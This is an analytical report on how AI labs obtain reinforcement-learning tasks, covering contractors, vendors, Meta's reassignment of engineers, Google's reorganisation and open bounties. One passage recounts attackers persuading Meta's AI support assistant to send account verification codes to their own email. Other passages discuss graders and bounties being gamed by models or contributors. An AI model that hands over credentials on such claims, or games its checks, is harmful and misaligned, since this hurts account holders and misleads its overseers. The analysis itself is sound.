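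The companies that make the original software are a third source, and they know best how their products behave in unusual cases. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnered with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms are private, but Barber and Denain think it likely that such companies often help create environments or tasks. Some software companies would rather keep agents out. Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most others, and Google has tightened limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy.

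Labs may also buy raw material instead of finished tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code. A model can't look up a bug's fix on the web if the code was never there, so an abandoned private program may supply better tasks than a popular public one.

### Managing thousands of contractors

The people who write tasks are mostly contractors, often part-time. If Mercor's 30,000 contractors worked the 2.5 million hours it reported for a quarter, each averaged a little over six hours a week. Some presumably work far more, but the average contractor is far from what Erdil and colleagues had in mind, a full-time expert with months of experience on one subject.

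Motivation is a problem even when the pay is good. A researcher at a newer lab told Barber and Denain that contractors need to be motivated as well as paid, and described motivating them and controlling quality as "the grunt work" of the business. The contractors' work may also help to replace them. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, that one contractor who had trained models for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

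That contractor doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating answers too. This is probably right for preference training, where one careless rater among hundreds has little effect on the average. Tasks offer less protection, because if one person writes a faulty rubric and nobody checks it, that rubric is used to score every rollout on the task.

The same researcher asked how a lab can be sure that contractors aren't using language models. Cox found that some were, and reported in September 2026 that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for it, on projects that could involve more than ten thousand people. One of his sources said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

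Cox's report shows how hard it is to police contractors' use of AI. Internal instructions told reviewers not to use AI-detection programs because they are unreliable. Reviewers instead had to look for repeated words, characteristic punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They were also told to keep their reasons from the contractor, who could otherwise learn what to hide. Some honest people write quickly and use dashes often, so a lab that relies on such signs will probably dismiss a few of them. The report can't show how often people use AI to write reinforcement-learning tasks, because the contractors Cox describes mainly rated and criticised ChatGPT's answers, and he gives no total for the dismissals.

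Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. Foody, however, says that experts should use AI to fill an environment with emails and documents, and that Mercor has had success with an AI assistant that helps them write tasks and graders. These positions are compatible if Mercor decides where AI may help and checks the result. Secret use by a contractor is harmful because the lab gets a model's judgement when it is paying for an expert's.

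Better checking can double the cost of labour. If a second expert takes ten hours to solve a task blind, at $150 an hour, the check adds $1,500. It fails if the second expert secretly uses AI, because the lab then learns only that a model could solve the task. Having experts work under supervision on a computer controlled by the vendor would prevent some of this, but people with well-paid professional jobs may not accept those conditions for six extra hours of work a week.

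It matters less who wrote the test for a coding task, because a lab can check the test by running it against good and bad solutions. Legal and financial tasks need more human checking, and these are also the fields where labs depend most on outside experts. One vendor's founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by how many tasks it could produce at the quality customers required.

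### Buying or building

A lab gets tasks sooner by buying them than by making them. Copying websites involves a lot of routine programming, and Kourabi and Patel say labs outsource much of it because doing it themselves would be slow. Few labs would want to recruit lawyers, doctors and bankers for one project and then find them something else to do. A vendor can move these people between customers, and can sell a ready-made collection of tasks to several labs that couldn't each justify the cost of making it.

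Foody argues that these economies are large, since the best labs still use vendors. But some of those labs are moving work in-house, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more" of this recently. OpenAI was building its own team to manage human data, and it has an internal contractor platform called Feather. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" from the start.

Part of the reason is the vendor's margin, which in Foody's example would be $500 on a $2,000 task. A lab buying 50,000 such tasks a month would pay $300 million a year in margins, enough to run a large recruiting and checking operation. A newer lab buying 500 tasks a year would pay $250,000, which might not cover the salary of one good engineer to replace the vendor. Saving the margin is therefore a good reason for the largest buyers to build their own tasks, but for few others.

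Secrecy is another reason for labs to make tasks themselves, and it can matter more than the savings. A vendor that receives an order for 5,000 chip design tasks learns what the lab plans to improve next. After Meta absorbed much of Scale AI, then one of the largest data vendors, several labs mostly stopped buying from it so that Meta wouldn't see which data they wanted most. Exclusive contracts don't remove this risk, because the vendor still knows what it made and may later have a new owner.

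Labs also have expertise that no vendor can easily match. Their researchers know more than most contractors about training models, so AI research tasks are a natural choice for in-house work. Newer developers such as Cursor can build tasks from how people use their products. However, an employee's time is expensive, and an engineer who writes tasks isn't doing the job they were hired for. Meta accepted this tradeoff in 2026 when it argued for using its own employees instead of contractors.

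## Reassigning a company's own engineers: Meta in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Meta reassigned several thousand of its engineers to make tasks and other training data for its AI models. It is the largest known case of a company using its own staff this way. Journalists based their reports on internal memos and on employees who spoke anonymously. The fullest account of the work comes from Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, and is openly hostile to Meta's decision.

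### From volunteers to a draft

Meta set up the unit, Applied AI Engineering, in March under Maher Saba, a vice president in its virtual-reality division. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* summarises the founding memo. One team would work on interfaces and tools, and another on tasks, data collection and evaluations. The two teams would build a "data engine" for Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which develops the company's models. Each manager would have up to 50 people.

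Saba first asked for volunteers, but by April he was requiring engineers to transfer, which some employees called "the draft". Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) quotes his memo telling staff that Meta was moving its "strongest talent" into the unit and that "the transfers aren't optional". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that in May the company told managers to present the unit as a priority that came "directly from Mark" Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

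The reassignments coincided with mass layoffs. Reuters' *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that on 18 May Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, told staff that the company would move 7,000 of them to new AI initiatives. Two days later, Meta began laying off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce. The company had promised that people who joined Saba's unit would be safe from the layoffs, so some of them were probably relieved as well as angry.

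The anger became public in June. During a livestream open to thousands of staff, an employee interrupted the presenters and asked them to pass on an insult to a senior executive, according to Wired's account, relayed in Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026). Another employee told Wired that the unit was "literally the gulag". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer and Saba's manager, conceded that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit to the people it had moved there, according to the website The State of AI. The same site describes a June memo, first reported by Business Insider, that let people choose whether to stay. Zuckerberg promised that month that there would be no more mass layoffs in 2026, according to Mediaite's *Meta Employee Hijacks Livestreamed Meeting and Rants About Top Exec*.

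The choice came about two months after the first compulsory transfers. In early September, Orosz's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* still described teams that had struggled after losing engineers, but did not give the number who had come back. There appears to be no public count of how many people left the unit or how many remained at the end of 2026.

### What the headcounts measure

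Press reports give very different figures for the number of people involved, mostly because they count different groups:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | Saba's unit around 20 May, while transfers were still going on | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 4,000–5,000 | Software engineers in the unit in June | Orosz |
| About 6,500 | Everyone in the unit in June, including product managers | Orosz, Stan |
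| 7,000 | People Meta was moving to several AI initiatives in May | Reuters |

Gale's 7,000 included people moving to at least three other groups. One was developing AI agents for Meta's internal work, another was measuring productivity, and Meta had not yet described the third. If all 6,500 people in Saba's unit were among the 7,000, only 500 would be left for the other groups. More likely, Saba's unit includes some people Gale didn't count, such as the volunteers from March.

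It's also unclear how many of the 6,500 made tasks. Orosz calls the group Agent Data Optimisation, and the essay *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI* treats this as Meta's internal name for the whole of Applied AI. But the founding memo also provided for a tools team, whose work would have been closer to ordinary software development. So probably fewer than 6,500 people, and possibly far fewer, were writing tasks full-time.

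Orosz puts Meta's total at around 25,000 engineers, so the unit took 16–20% of them. In June he wrote that core teams were losing 30–50% of their engineers, and in September he gave a lower range of 20–30% for product and infrastructure teams.

### What the engineers did

Most of the daily work Orosz describes resembles contributing to Terminal-Bench. An engineer thinks of a task for the model, writes tests to check the result, and packages everything in a container using Harbor, the open-source toolkit described earlier. The engineer then reads the code the AI writes, often comparing attempts by several models, and gives feedback.

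Only part of this work is data labelling, though Orosz and many of his sources use the term for all of it. Labelling means judging something that already exists. Orosz gives the example of deciding whether a website looks good, and says this kind of work was less common. Writing a task and its tests is closer to programming. Grading the model's code falls between the two, because the grades can serve as preference data, but a careful grader may also notice that a bad solution passed the tests.

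Employees told Wired that most of their work involved creating material to test AI models, according to Mediaite. This doesn't contradict Orosz, because an evaluation has the same parts as a training task. But Meta would have had to keep the two separate, because a model trained on an evaluation would get a misleadingly high score on it.

The same employees said the work wasn't especially difficult but lacked the creativity and technical challenge they had expected at Meta. Orosz thinks the work does need good engineers but "gets repetitive really quickly". Most of the people he spoke to found it hard to stay motivated. One engineer made it enjoyable, mainly by switching between technologies and setting personal challenges, and expected the job to include more ordinary software engineering later.

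Mann reports in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that Meta's guidelines for the unit also strictly limited task authors' use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks in case output from those agents ended up in its training data. The limits presumably slowed the work.

### Why Meta chose employees

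The Information describes Meta as racing to catch up in coding with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding agents its own engineers had been using. A better coding model was also central to Meta's plans for its workforce. According to Reuters, Saba's stated goal was for AI agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products while people monitored them.

A second argument, from The State of AI, is that synthetic data has reached a quality ceiling and that further progress on hard coding problems requires new examples, written by people, that current models can't solve. This is the site's own explanation, and it is too strong as a general claim, because Alibaba and Xiaomi have generated many useful coding tasks. It is more convincing for tasks that every current model fails, because a person still has to confirm that they can be solved. Working on such tasks would have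 been an excellent use of Meta's best people, but employees' complaints about repetitive and fairly easy work suggest that many of them were not doing so.

Zuckerberg reportedly also believes that employees do this work better than contractors, and there are good reasons to think so. Meta's engineers have worked on systems that serve billions of people, which few contractors have done. Employees can also work on tasks all week instead of for a few hours in the evening, and using them keeps vendors from learning what Meta wants its next model to do. Meta was familiar with contract work too, since it had bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025 and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI strategy. Orosz thinks the whole programme came from Wang's experience of running a data company.

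If 4,500 engineers each spent 40 hours a week on this work, they would supply about 2.3 million hours a quarter, nearly as many as the 2.5 million Mercor reported for all its experts. Orosz says vendors offer developers more than $100 an hour. At $100, those hours would cost about $940 million a year, less than 1% of the $125–145 billion that Meta planned to spend in 2026. Meta could therefore have afforded contractors. Using employees instead makes sense only if they were better, faster to organise or easier to keep quiet, and if that advantage outweighed the value of what they would otherwise have built.

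### Recording how employees use computers

In April, Meta also began collecting training data from employees who stayed in their usual jobs. Its Model Capability Initiative software recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of staff in the United States. In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that agents meant to use computers "need real examples of how people actually use them". The Next Web reports from the memo announcing the programme that the recordings would cover a set list of work applications and websites, and that staff could contribute "by just doing their daily work".

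A recording gives a model an example to imitate, but it isn't a reinforcement-learning task. To make a task from a recording of an employee filing an expense claim, someone would still have to build a copy of the expense system and write a grader for the finished claim. The recordings could help by showing which jobs people do most often and where they get stuck.

Employees objected mainly on privacy grounds, because people also use work computers to check a bank account or answer a personal email. At first, Meta gave them no way to opt out. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta said it wouldn't use the recordings in performance reviews and had safeguards for sensitive content. Many employees weren't satisfied, and more than 1,000 had signed a petition against the programme by mid-May, rising to more than 1,600 by the time of the June protests.

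In June, Meta partly relented and let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption, according to a Reuters report that Orosz quotes. Engineers told Orosz that data protection rules had kept Meta from introducing the system in the United Kingdom.

Accounts differ slightly on how Meta planned to use the data. The company described the data as training material for its models. Four employees told The New York Times that Saba's unit would use it to create AI tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both could be true if the tools were agents trained on the recordings. Neither account shows that Meta has trained a released model on them.

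### What other teams lost

The most concrete objection to the reassignments is that Meta took people from work that needed them. Infrastructure and security teams were among the most affected, and engineers told Orosz that in some cases the best people had been reassigned. Some had knowledge that nobody else on their team had.

Orosz connects these losses to a security failure at Instagram. On 30 May, attackers took over accounts, including the Obama White House's, by telling Meta's AI support assistant that each account had been hacked and asking it to send a verification code to their own email address. His sources said Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its staff to layoffs and data work, and some of its most senior members were now making training tasks. They also said the faulty change looked as if AI had written and reviewed it without human involvement.

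The failure has several possible causes, and Orosz's evidence doesn't separate them. Even a full team might have missed the fault if everyone was letting AI approve AI's code, though an attentive reviewer might have caught it on a small team. *Big implications of US banning Anthropic’s new model, Fable* (Orosz, 2026) also reports that the teams that deal with abuse on Meta's platforms were overstretched before any of this happened. The reassignments probably made a failure like this more likely, but it would be unfair to blame them for all of it.

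Meta answered that AI would allow smaller teams to do the same work. The idea came from Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, a plan that Reuters uncovered in August. It would have shrunk many teams by as much as 60% through layoffs and transfers. Meta dropped the second round of cuts, due in November, just before the first round began. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) concludes that the AI wasn't good enough. If so, Meta moved engineers off their teams before it had AI that could replace them. Orosz also heard that Meta had cancelled layoffs in several British infrastructure and security teams, which suggests that managers knew those teams had no one to spare.

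### Morale and resignations

It is hard to know how many people in the unit were unhappy. Wired spoke to three current employees, one of whom claimed that "almost all" of their colleagues were, and unhappy people are more likely to talk to reporters. Bosworth's assessment is more persuasive because he had good reason to sound positive. He told staff that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been", but he was describing the whole company, which had also laid people off and introduced the recording software.

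The same difficulty applies to resignations. Interviewing.io, a company that helps engineers prepare for job interviews, had far more sign-ups from Meta in May than a year earlier. By August, Orosz, in *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave*, was describing departures that followed the layoffs and reassignments. But after a tenth of the company lost their jobs, employees might well have started looking for work elsewhere even if they had not been transferred to Saba's unit.

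Meta responded by promising better communication and giving some engineers generous share grants to stay. The grants went to people it considered essential on the remaining teams, so they did little for the engineers it had already moved. One engineer told Orosz that receiving a grant had helped them decide to leave as soon as possible, because they were bitter about having so little control over their work.

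Some of the bitterness came from a suspicion that Meta wanted people to resign, which would let it shrink without paying for more layoffs. Moving people to jobs they hate is one way to push them out, and Project OT gives the suspicion some support. Shanklin, summarising the Reuters investigation, says the planned reductions included pushing out workers whom Meta saw as weaker performers.

The way Meta chose people for the unit suggests that it was not trying to make them quit. Saba asked leaders across the company to identify strong engineers, and team members confirmed to Orosz that some of the best had gone to the unit. Meta also protected the unit from layoffs. It may still have welcomed some of the resignations, but driving out its strongest engineers while it was trying to catch up in coding would have made very little sense.

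Employees had better grounds for fearing that they were training their own replacements. Saba had said openly that agents should do most of the work, and Project OT would have cut jobs on that basis. If the plan succeeded, an engineer who wrote excellent tasks would make their old team's work easier to automate. Better communication couldn't have solved this problem, because the engineers had understood the plan correctly.

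### What a manager could learn

A company that wants thousands of task authors in three months probably can't rely on volunteers. Saba tried, then made transfers compulsory within weeks. But an engineer who resents the job may write weak tests without anyone noticing. Although none of the reports shows that Meta's engineers did this, the risk is a good reason to start with a smaller group of volunteers and add more people only once the company can check their work.

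Meta's structure, with 50 engineers to a manager, made checking harder. If each engineer finishes a task every ten hours, the figure Foody used for a typical expert task, the group produces 200 tasks a week. Spending an hour trying to cheat each new grader, as A.Team recommends, would then take 200 hours a week, or five full-time reviewers. One manager couldn't do that alone, and some of the strongest engineers would be more useful reviewing tasks than writing them.

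If a company has to compel engineers to move, it can limit how many it takes from any one team. Orosz estimates that a team needs at least six engineers to share responsibility for urgent faults without wearing them out, so a team of ten that loses five falls below that number. Meta would have done less damage by taking one or two people from more teams and leaving security teams alone.

Engineers also need to know when they can go back. Orosz doesn't mention a fixed end date, and he expects a long stay to harm an engineer's career. But a very short rotation would waste the time it takes to learn the work, and Erdil and colleagues argue that good tasks come from people who have spent months on a subject. Six months with a guaranteed return to the old team might be a reasonable compromise, though this is a guess and hasn't been tested at Meta.

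Saba has also tried a much less disruptive approach that keeps engineers on their teams. The Information reports that he asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's own coding agent, and to submit corrections when it made a mistake. He says this has already improved Meta's models, but he runs the effort. The corrections come from problems that somebody needed to solve. But a correction isn't a finished task, so a smaller group of specialists would still have to write the prompt and the tests.

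Meta's performance reviews depend heavily on numbers, which makes it difficult to decide how to credit engineers for tasks. When employees learned that managers would look at how much AI they used, many used it just to raise their totals, according to Orosz. The company used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. If it had counted tasks in the same way, it would probably have received many easy ones. Meta would do better to give credit for tasks that pass an audit and prove useful in training, and to give the same credit for finding a serious fault in another person's task.

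Task writers would then need to learn what happened to their work. One employee complained to Wired of having "zero purpose in life all of a sudden". Engineers who had built products for hundreds of millions of people were now sending tasks to another department every week. Meta could have told them each task's pass rate, whether an auditor had found a way to cheat it, and whether it had been used in training. A lab has good reason to withhold this information from a contractor who may work for a competitor next month, but much less reason to withhold it from its own staff.

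## Centralised and decentralised efforts compared

Meta created the clearest large example of a centralised effort when it moved thousands of engineers into one unit. Much of the argument about that unit was about who should write tasks. A lab also has to decide what its model should learn next, which finished tasks are good enough to use, and how to run and combine them in training. A lab can centralise any of these four decisions without centralising the others. For example, product teams might write their own tasks while a central group tests them and rejects the bad ones.

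### Setting priorities

Every team can argue that the model should practise more of the team's kind of work. A central unit can compare these claims, reject some of them, and assign people to work on a weakness in the model that no team is responsible for.

The drawback of centralising is that a mistake by the central unit affects the whole model. Teams that deal with users tend to be the first to hear what the model does badly, but if they need permission to act, the lab may take months to respond. One compromise is for the central unit to set each domain's budget and let the domain's team choose which skills to work on.

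### Writing the tasks

The case for many teams is strongest where tasks depend on what a company's staff know. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Brown of Prime Intellect asks whether a company would rather employ the smartest person in history or someone who has worked there for 30 years. Sometimes, he says, you want the second. His company sells tools to businesses that want to train models on their staff's knowledge, so the view suits his business, but it's hard to disagree with for much office work. For example, an engineer in a central unit would have to ask which refunds need a second approval, while an experienced customer-service manager would already know.

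Teams can also be quicker. Someone in accounts who sees the model misread an invoice can describe the failure while the details are fresh, without having to persuade another department that it matters.

Central writers do better when several domains need the same expensive environment. If five teams each bought a $300,000 copy of Slack and wrote 300 tasks for it, the copies would add $1,000 to the cost of each task, whereas one shared copy would add $200. Full-time writers also learn more about how models cheat than a lawyer who writes two tasks a month. A sensible division of labour is for central engineers to build the environments and for experts in each domain to supply the problems and correct answers.

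### Accepting them

A team shouldn't have final approval over its own tasks, particularly if its managers track how many it produces. In a hypothetical example, five teams each contribute 2,000 tasks. If four of them have faults in 5% of their tasks and the fifth has faults in 40%, the fifth team supplies 800 of the 1,200 faulty tasks. If each team sets its own standard, the faults may go unnoticed until the model has trained on those tasks.

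Central reviewers can apply one standard to every team's tasks. They can run the reference solution, try to cheat the grader and read the model's attempts. But in a legal task, they may be unable to tell whether a contract limits a company's liability to $2 million, so the lab needs a second lawyer to check. It therefore makes sense to require two approvals, one from an expert in the domain who didn't write the task and one from a central reviewer who has tested the grader. This takes longer, and if the central unit has too few reviewers, teams will lose most of the speed they gained by writing their own tasks.

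### Running the software and setting the mix

If every team packages its tasks in the same format, the lab can run the same tests on all of them and use them in any training run. But a format that is too rigid can make it hard to use new kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Brown expects people to keep inventing new kinds, and says Prime Intellect defines an environment broadly for that reason.

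Somebody also has to set the training mix, meaning the share of training that each kind of task receives. Otherwise, the teams that produce the most tasks set it by accident. If the same five teams have 2,000 tasks each and training picks tasks at random, each domain gets 20%. If the coding team then builds a pipeline that increases its total to 50,000, coding's share rises to 86%, and the other four domains get less than 4% each. Coding gets that share because its tasks are the easiest to generate, not because anyone decided it was worth that much.

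Tasks from all the domains train one model, so a change that helps one team can hurt another, and five teams probably could not each control the mix. A lab could instead let each team train its own specialist model, then fine-tune one model on the specialists' best attempts, a method Brown describes for making a small model from a large one. The teams would be more independent, but the lab would pay for several training runs, and someone would still have to decide how many attempts to take from each specialist.

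### Google moves towards the centre

Google brought more of its AI work under central control during 2026, partly because its models had fallen behind in coding. In the spring, Google DeepMind formed a team of researchers and engineers to improve its Gemini models' programming skills. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pretraining, led the team, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which summarises a report by The Information. The team concentrated on long jobs such as writing software from scratch, in which the model has to read files and work out what the user wants. The article gives no headcount and doesn't say who wrote the team's tasks.

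Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved in the coding effort. Brin told staff in a memo that they had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", and required every Gemini engineer to use Google's internal agents for complex work. Google was also relying more on models trained on its own code. It can't release these models to the public, but it can use them to speed up its engineers' work. These engineers see where the models fail, so they could be a good source of tasks, though the article doesn't mention Google using them that way.

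In June, the team reportedly became a "midtraining" group. Midtraining comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Environments can be useful at this stage too, since the data can include a model's successful attempts at tasks.

Accounts of why Google fell behind in coding point to different organisational faults. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on a failure to prioritise coding. One dated the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. On this account, Google's leaders chose the wrong priority. According to 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026), a Chinese digest of press reports,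 limited compute and disagreement among Gemini's several leaders left coding short of resources, which suggests instead that nobody could settle the disagreement.

Both may be true, but they call for different remedies. Giving one person more authority can end a disagreement between project leaders, though it doesn't stop that person from backing the wrong thing.

In August, Google gave Kavukcuoglu more authority. Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since he co-founded it, became its chair and handed daily operations to Kavukcuoglu. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* lists Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers. The people who build the model and those who hear from its users therefore have the same boss, which should make it easier to turn users' complaints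 into training tasks. Two of Gemini's original technical leaders, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to start a company.

The change was less abrupt than it looked, because Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year earlier, according to five sources cited by Cai (2026) in the Reuters report *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Woo had already described Kavukcuoglu in The Information as the person Brin messaged when he wanted AI chips allocated to a team or an employee moved. Much of the authority was therefore already concentrated when coding fell behind, which is a reason to doubt that concentrating it further would be enough.

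One DeepMind engineer, sceptical of the general approach, told Nolan that when something at Google is doing badly, the company's usual solution is "a huge reorg", with compute and priorities moved around. Another said that by the time a lab realises it has neglected something, months have passed and the matter "becomes political". Google's spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding, but said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

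### The Mechanize deal

On 5 August, the day Google announced the leadership change, Business Insider reported that the company was also negotiating with Mechanize, the task vendor whose founders had argued that cheap tasks waste compute. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google would pay more than $1.5 billion, hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 people to help evaluate and develop its models, and receive a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology. Mechanize was valued at $500 million in a funding round earlier in the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) gives much the same account, but both articles depend on Business Insider's four anonymous sources, so they don't confirm each other.

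Google completed the deal by September. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), also based on Business Insider's reporting, says Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had joined DeepMind in August and more than ten of its engineers had reportedly moved too. They were working mainly on midtraining. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. The article gives only the $1.5 billion price from the earlier talks, so the final price may differ.

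If Google did pay about that much, it could have bought 750,000 tasks at $2,000 each instead. It presumably thought that people who knew how to make excellent tasks were worth more than the tasks themselves. Mechanize's recent work also suited Borgeaud's team, because Google wanted Gemini to get better at writing software from scratch. In May, Mechanize had published a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates the handheld games console, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

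Google's deal with Mechanize is usually described as a purchase of talent, and it moved some task writers from the vendor into the lab. Mechanize kept its technology and licensed it to Google non-exclusively, so it can also supply it to Google's competitors. Google was paying for the recruits' future work and for the chance to have them sit next to the people training Gemini.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

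Less is public about how the other labs divide the work. Anthropic seems to decentralise the writing of tasks but centralise their format. Outside analysts Kourabi and Patel report that it requires most of its vendors to use a common framework, which lets the vendors compete on the tasks while Anthropic tests them all in the same way. This doesn't show whether one group at Anthropic accepts every task or separate groups each buy for their own domain.

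OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* describes a central team that produced o1 and o3 and develops the company's reinforcement-learning methods. Applicants need to be able to run quick experiments and debug a large body of machine-learning code, but the advertisement doesn't specify who makes the tasks. The base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 is roughly $150 to $220 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, before shares. A researcher who spends a week writing tasks therefore costs at least as much as the $150-an-hour expert in Foody's example, and isn't improving the training methods that week.

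Outside accounts of OpenAI's human-data team and its contractor platform, Feather, suggest a more centralised operation than Anthropic's. However, many research groups could just as well share a central platform and each write their own instructions.

xAI's use of in-house "AI tutors" instead of a vendor's contractors is similarly ambiguous. xAI employs the tutors, but either a central group or individual teams could decide what they write and whether it is good enough. For example, a lab can hire a thousand tutors centrally and then assign a hundred to each of ten teams.

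### Open contribution and bounties

Prime Intellect's Environments Hub decentralises the work much further than any of these labs. It is a public platform, modelled on GitHub, where people publish environments that others can use to test or train models. Everyone shares the same software, but contributors choose what to build and write the tasks, and each user decides which environments to trust and how to combine them.

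The main attraction of decentralised efforts is variety. A hospital pharmacist or a specialist in an obscure programming language can contribute a task that no central planner would have thought of. Brown and his colleague Johannes Hagemann also want small companies to be able to improve a model on the work their own product involves, as frontier labs do. Hagemann's favourite example is Cursor, which trained its first Composer model with the tools people use in Cursor. The task writers there are very close to the users, because the product serves as the training environment.

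Open contribution doesn't produce the tasks a lab most needs unless someone gives contributors a reason to make them. One way to do this is to offer bounties: a sponsor, such as Prime Intellect, publishes a description of an environment it wants and the price it will pay to whoever delivers an acceptable version. This gives the sponsor back some control over priorities without its having to employ anyone.

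Bounties can also be gamed, much as rewards can in training. Contributors are paid for passing the sponsor's checks, so if the checks are weak, people will submit poor work that passes. For example, if the bounty for a copy of a shopping site requires only that the reference solution succeeds, a contributor can earn it with a site on which nothing else works. Careful checking fixes this, but it requires expert reviewers, who may cost the sponsor more than the bounties.

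The quality of the Hub's environments is uncertain, and the interview is weak evidence because Brown and Hagemann are promoting the platform. Terminal-Bench also takes tasks from outside contributors, and its maintainers had to remove or repair more than a third of the tasks in version 3.0 despite several rounds of review. Environments that have had less review are unlikely to be better on average, although a careful specialist may produce an outstanding one.

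Openness also lets a frontier lab's competitors train on the same tasks, and models may find the published solutions online. A lab might reasonably use public environments for ideas, or to train models in common skills, and keep its hardest tasks private.

### Why comparing labs doesn't settle it

None of the cases above isolates the effect of structure, because the labs differ in too many other ways. The cases therefore don't show whether copying the organisation of the labs with the best models would help.

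Compute is the most obvious factor. Google's AI chips are in short supply even inside Google, and Cai reports tension between its cloud division and DeepMind over who gets them. If a lab gives its coding team too few chips, the team may do poorly even if it organises its task writing well.

The model a lab starts from matters just as much. Suppose two labs have identical tasks, but one lab's pretrained model solves 2% of attempts and the other's solves 25%. With eight rollouts per task, the second lab would get six times as many groups containing both successes and failures, and the way it organises task creation would look far better than it was.

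The effects of talent and structure are also hard to separate. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Zeki on hires and departures among researchers and advanced engineers. DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. For 2025, the ratios were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. The DeepMind figures cover different periods from the others, but the differences are large. People may be joining Anthropic because it is well organised, or it may look well organised because so many good people have joined. A quarter of those who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic, and they will have taken some of Google's methods with them.

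Timing makes it difficult to learn even from a single company's experience. By early August, Google said it had already begun training Gemini 4, before Kavukcuoglu's promotion or the completion of the Mechanize deal could have had much effect. If that model codes better than the last one, Borgeaud's team, Brin's extra attention and the new leadership could all have contributed.

These examples are also biased against central efforts. Meta and Google both concentrated people on coding because they were behind, so comparing them with Anthropic would make centralisation look harmful even if it was helping them catch up.

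A lab could get better evidence by running its own experiment. It could give a central group and a domain team the same budget to write finance tasks, train a copy of the same model on each set, and test both copies on tasks that neither group wrote. It would need to repeat the training several times because results vary between runs, as they did when Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared original and audited tasks. The experiment would compare only how well the two groups write tasks. It would not measure the effect of who sets priorities, which takes months to appear and involves the whole company.

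### An allocation for five domains

Until someone runs such experiments, a lab has to rely on judgement. A hypothetical lab is training one general model for coding, finance, law, customer service and biology. It has a team for each domain, a central unit of 12 people and $10 million a year to spend on tasks.

The head of the central unit sets priorities by dividing the budget: $3 million for coding, $2 million each for finance and law, and $1.5 million each for customer service and biology. Each team may spend a fifth of its share without approval. This gives the teams a total of $2 million for problems the central unit has overlooked, so work on a neglected skill can start before the next annual plan.

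The lab divides the writing and checking differently in each domain:

| Domain | Who writes the tasks | Who checks the content | What the central unit checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Central engineers, using an AI pipeline | Programmers who didn't build the pipeline | Automatic tests on every task, and a sample by hand |
| Finance | Accountants on the finance team | A second accountant, who solves the task blind | Whether correct workbooks with different layouts pass |
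| Law | Lawyers hired through a vendor | A lawyer on the lab's staff | Whether rubric scores match lawyers' rankings of attempts |
| Customer service | Support staff, starting from users' complaints | A manager from another support team | Whether the grader detects unwanted changes to the database |
| Biology | Scientists at a partner company | A biologist on the lab's staff | Whether the model can find the published answer |

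The central unit writes the tasks itself only for coding, because existing code supplies most of the answers and the hard part is building a reliable pipeline. The other domains depend on people who know the work.

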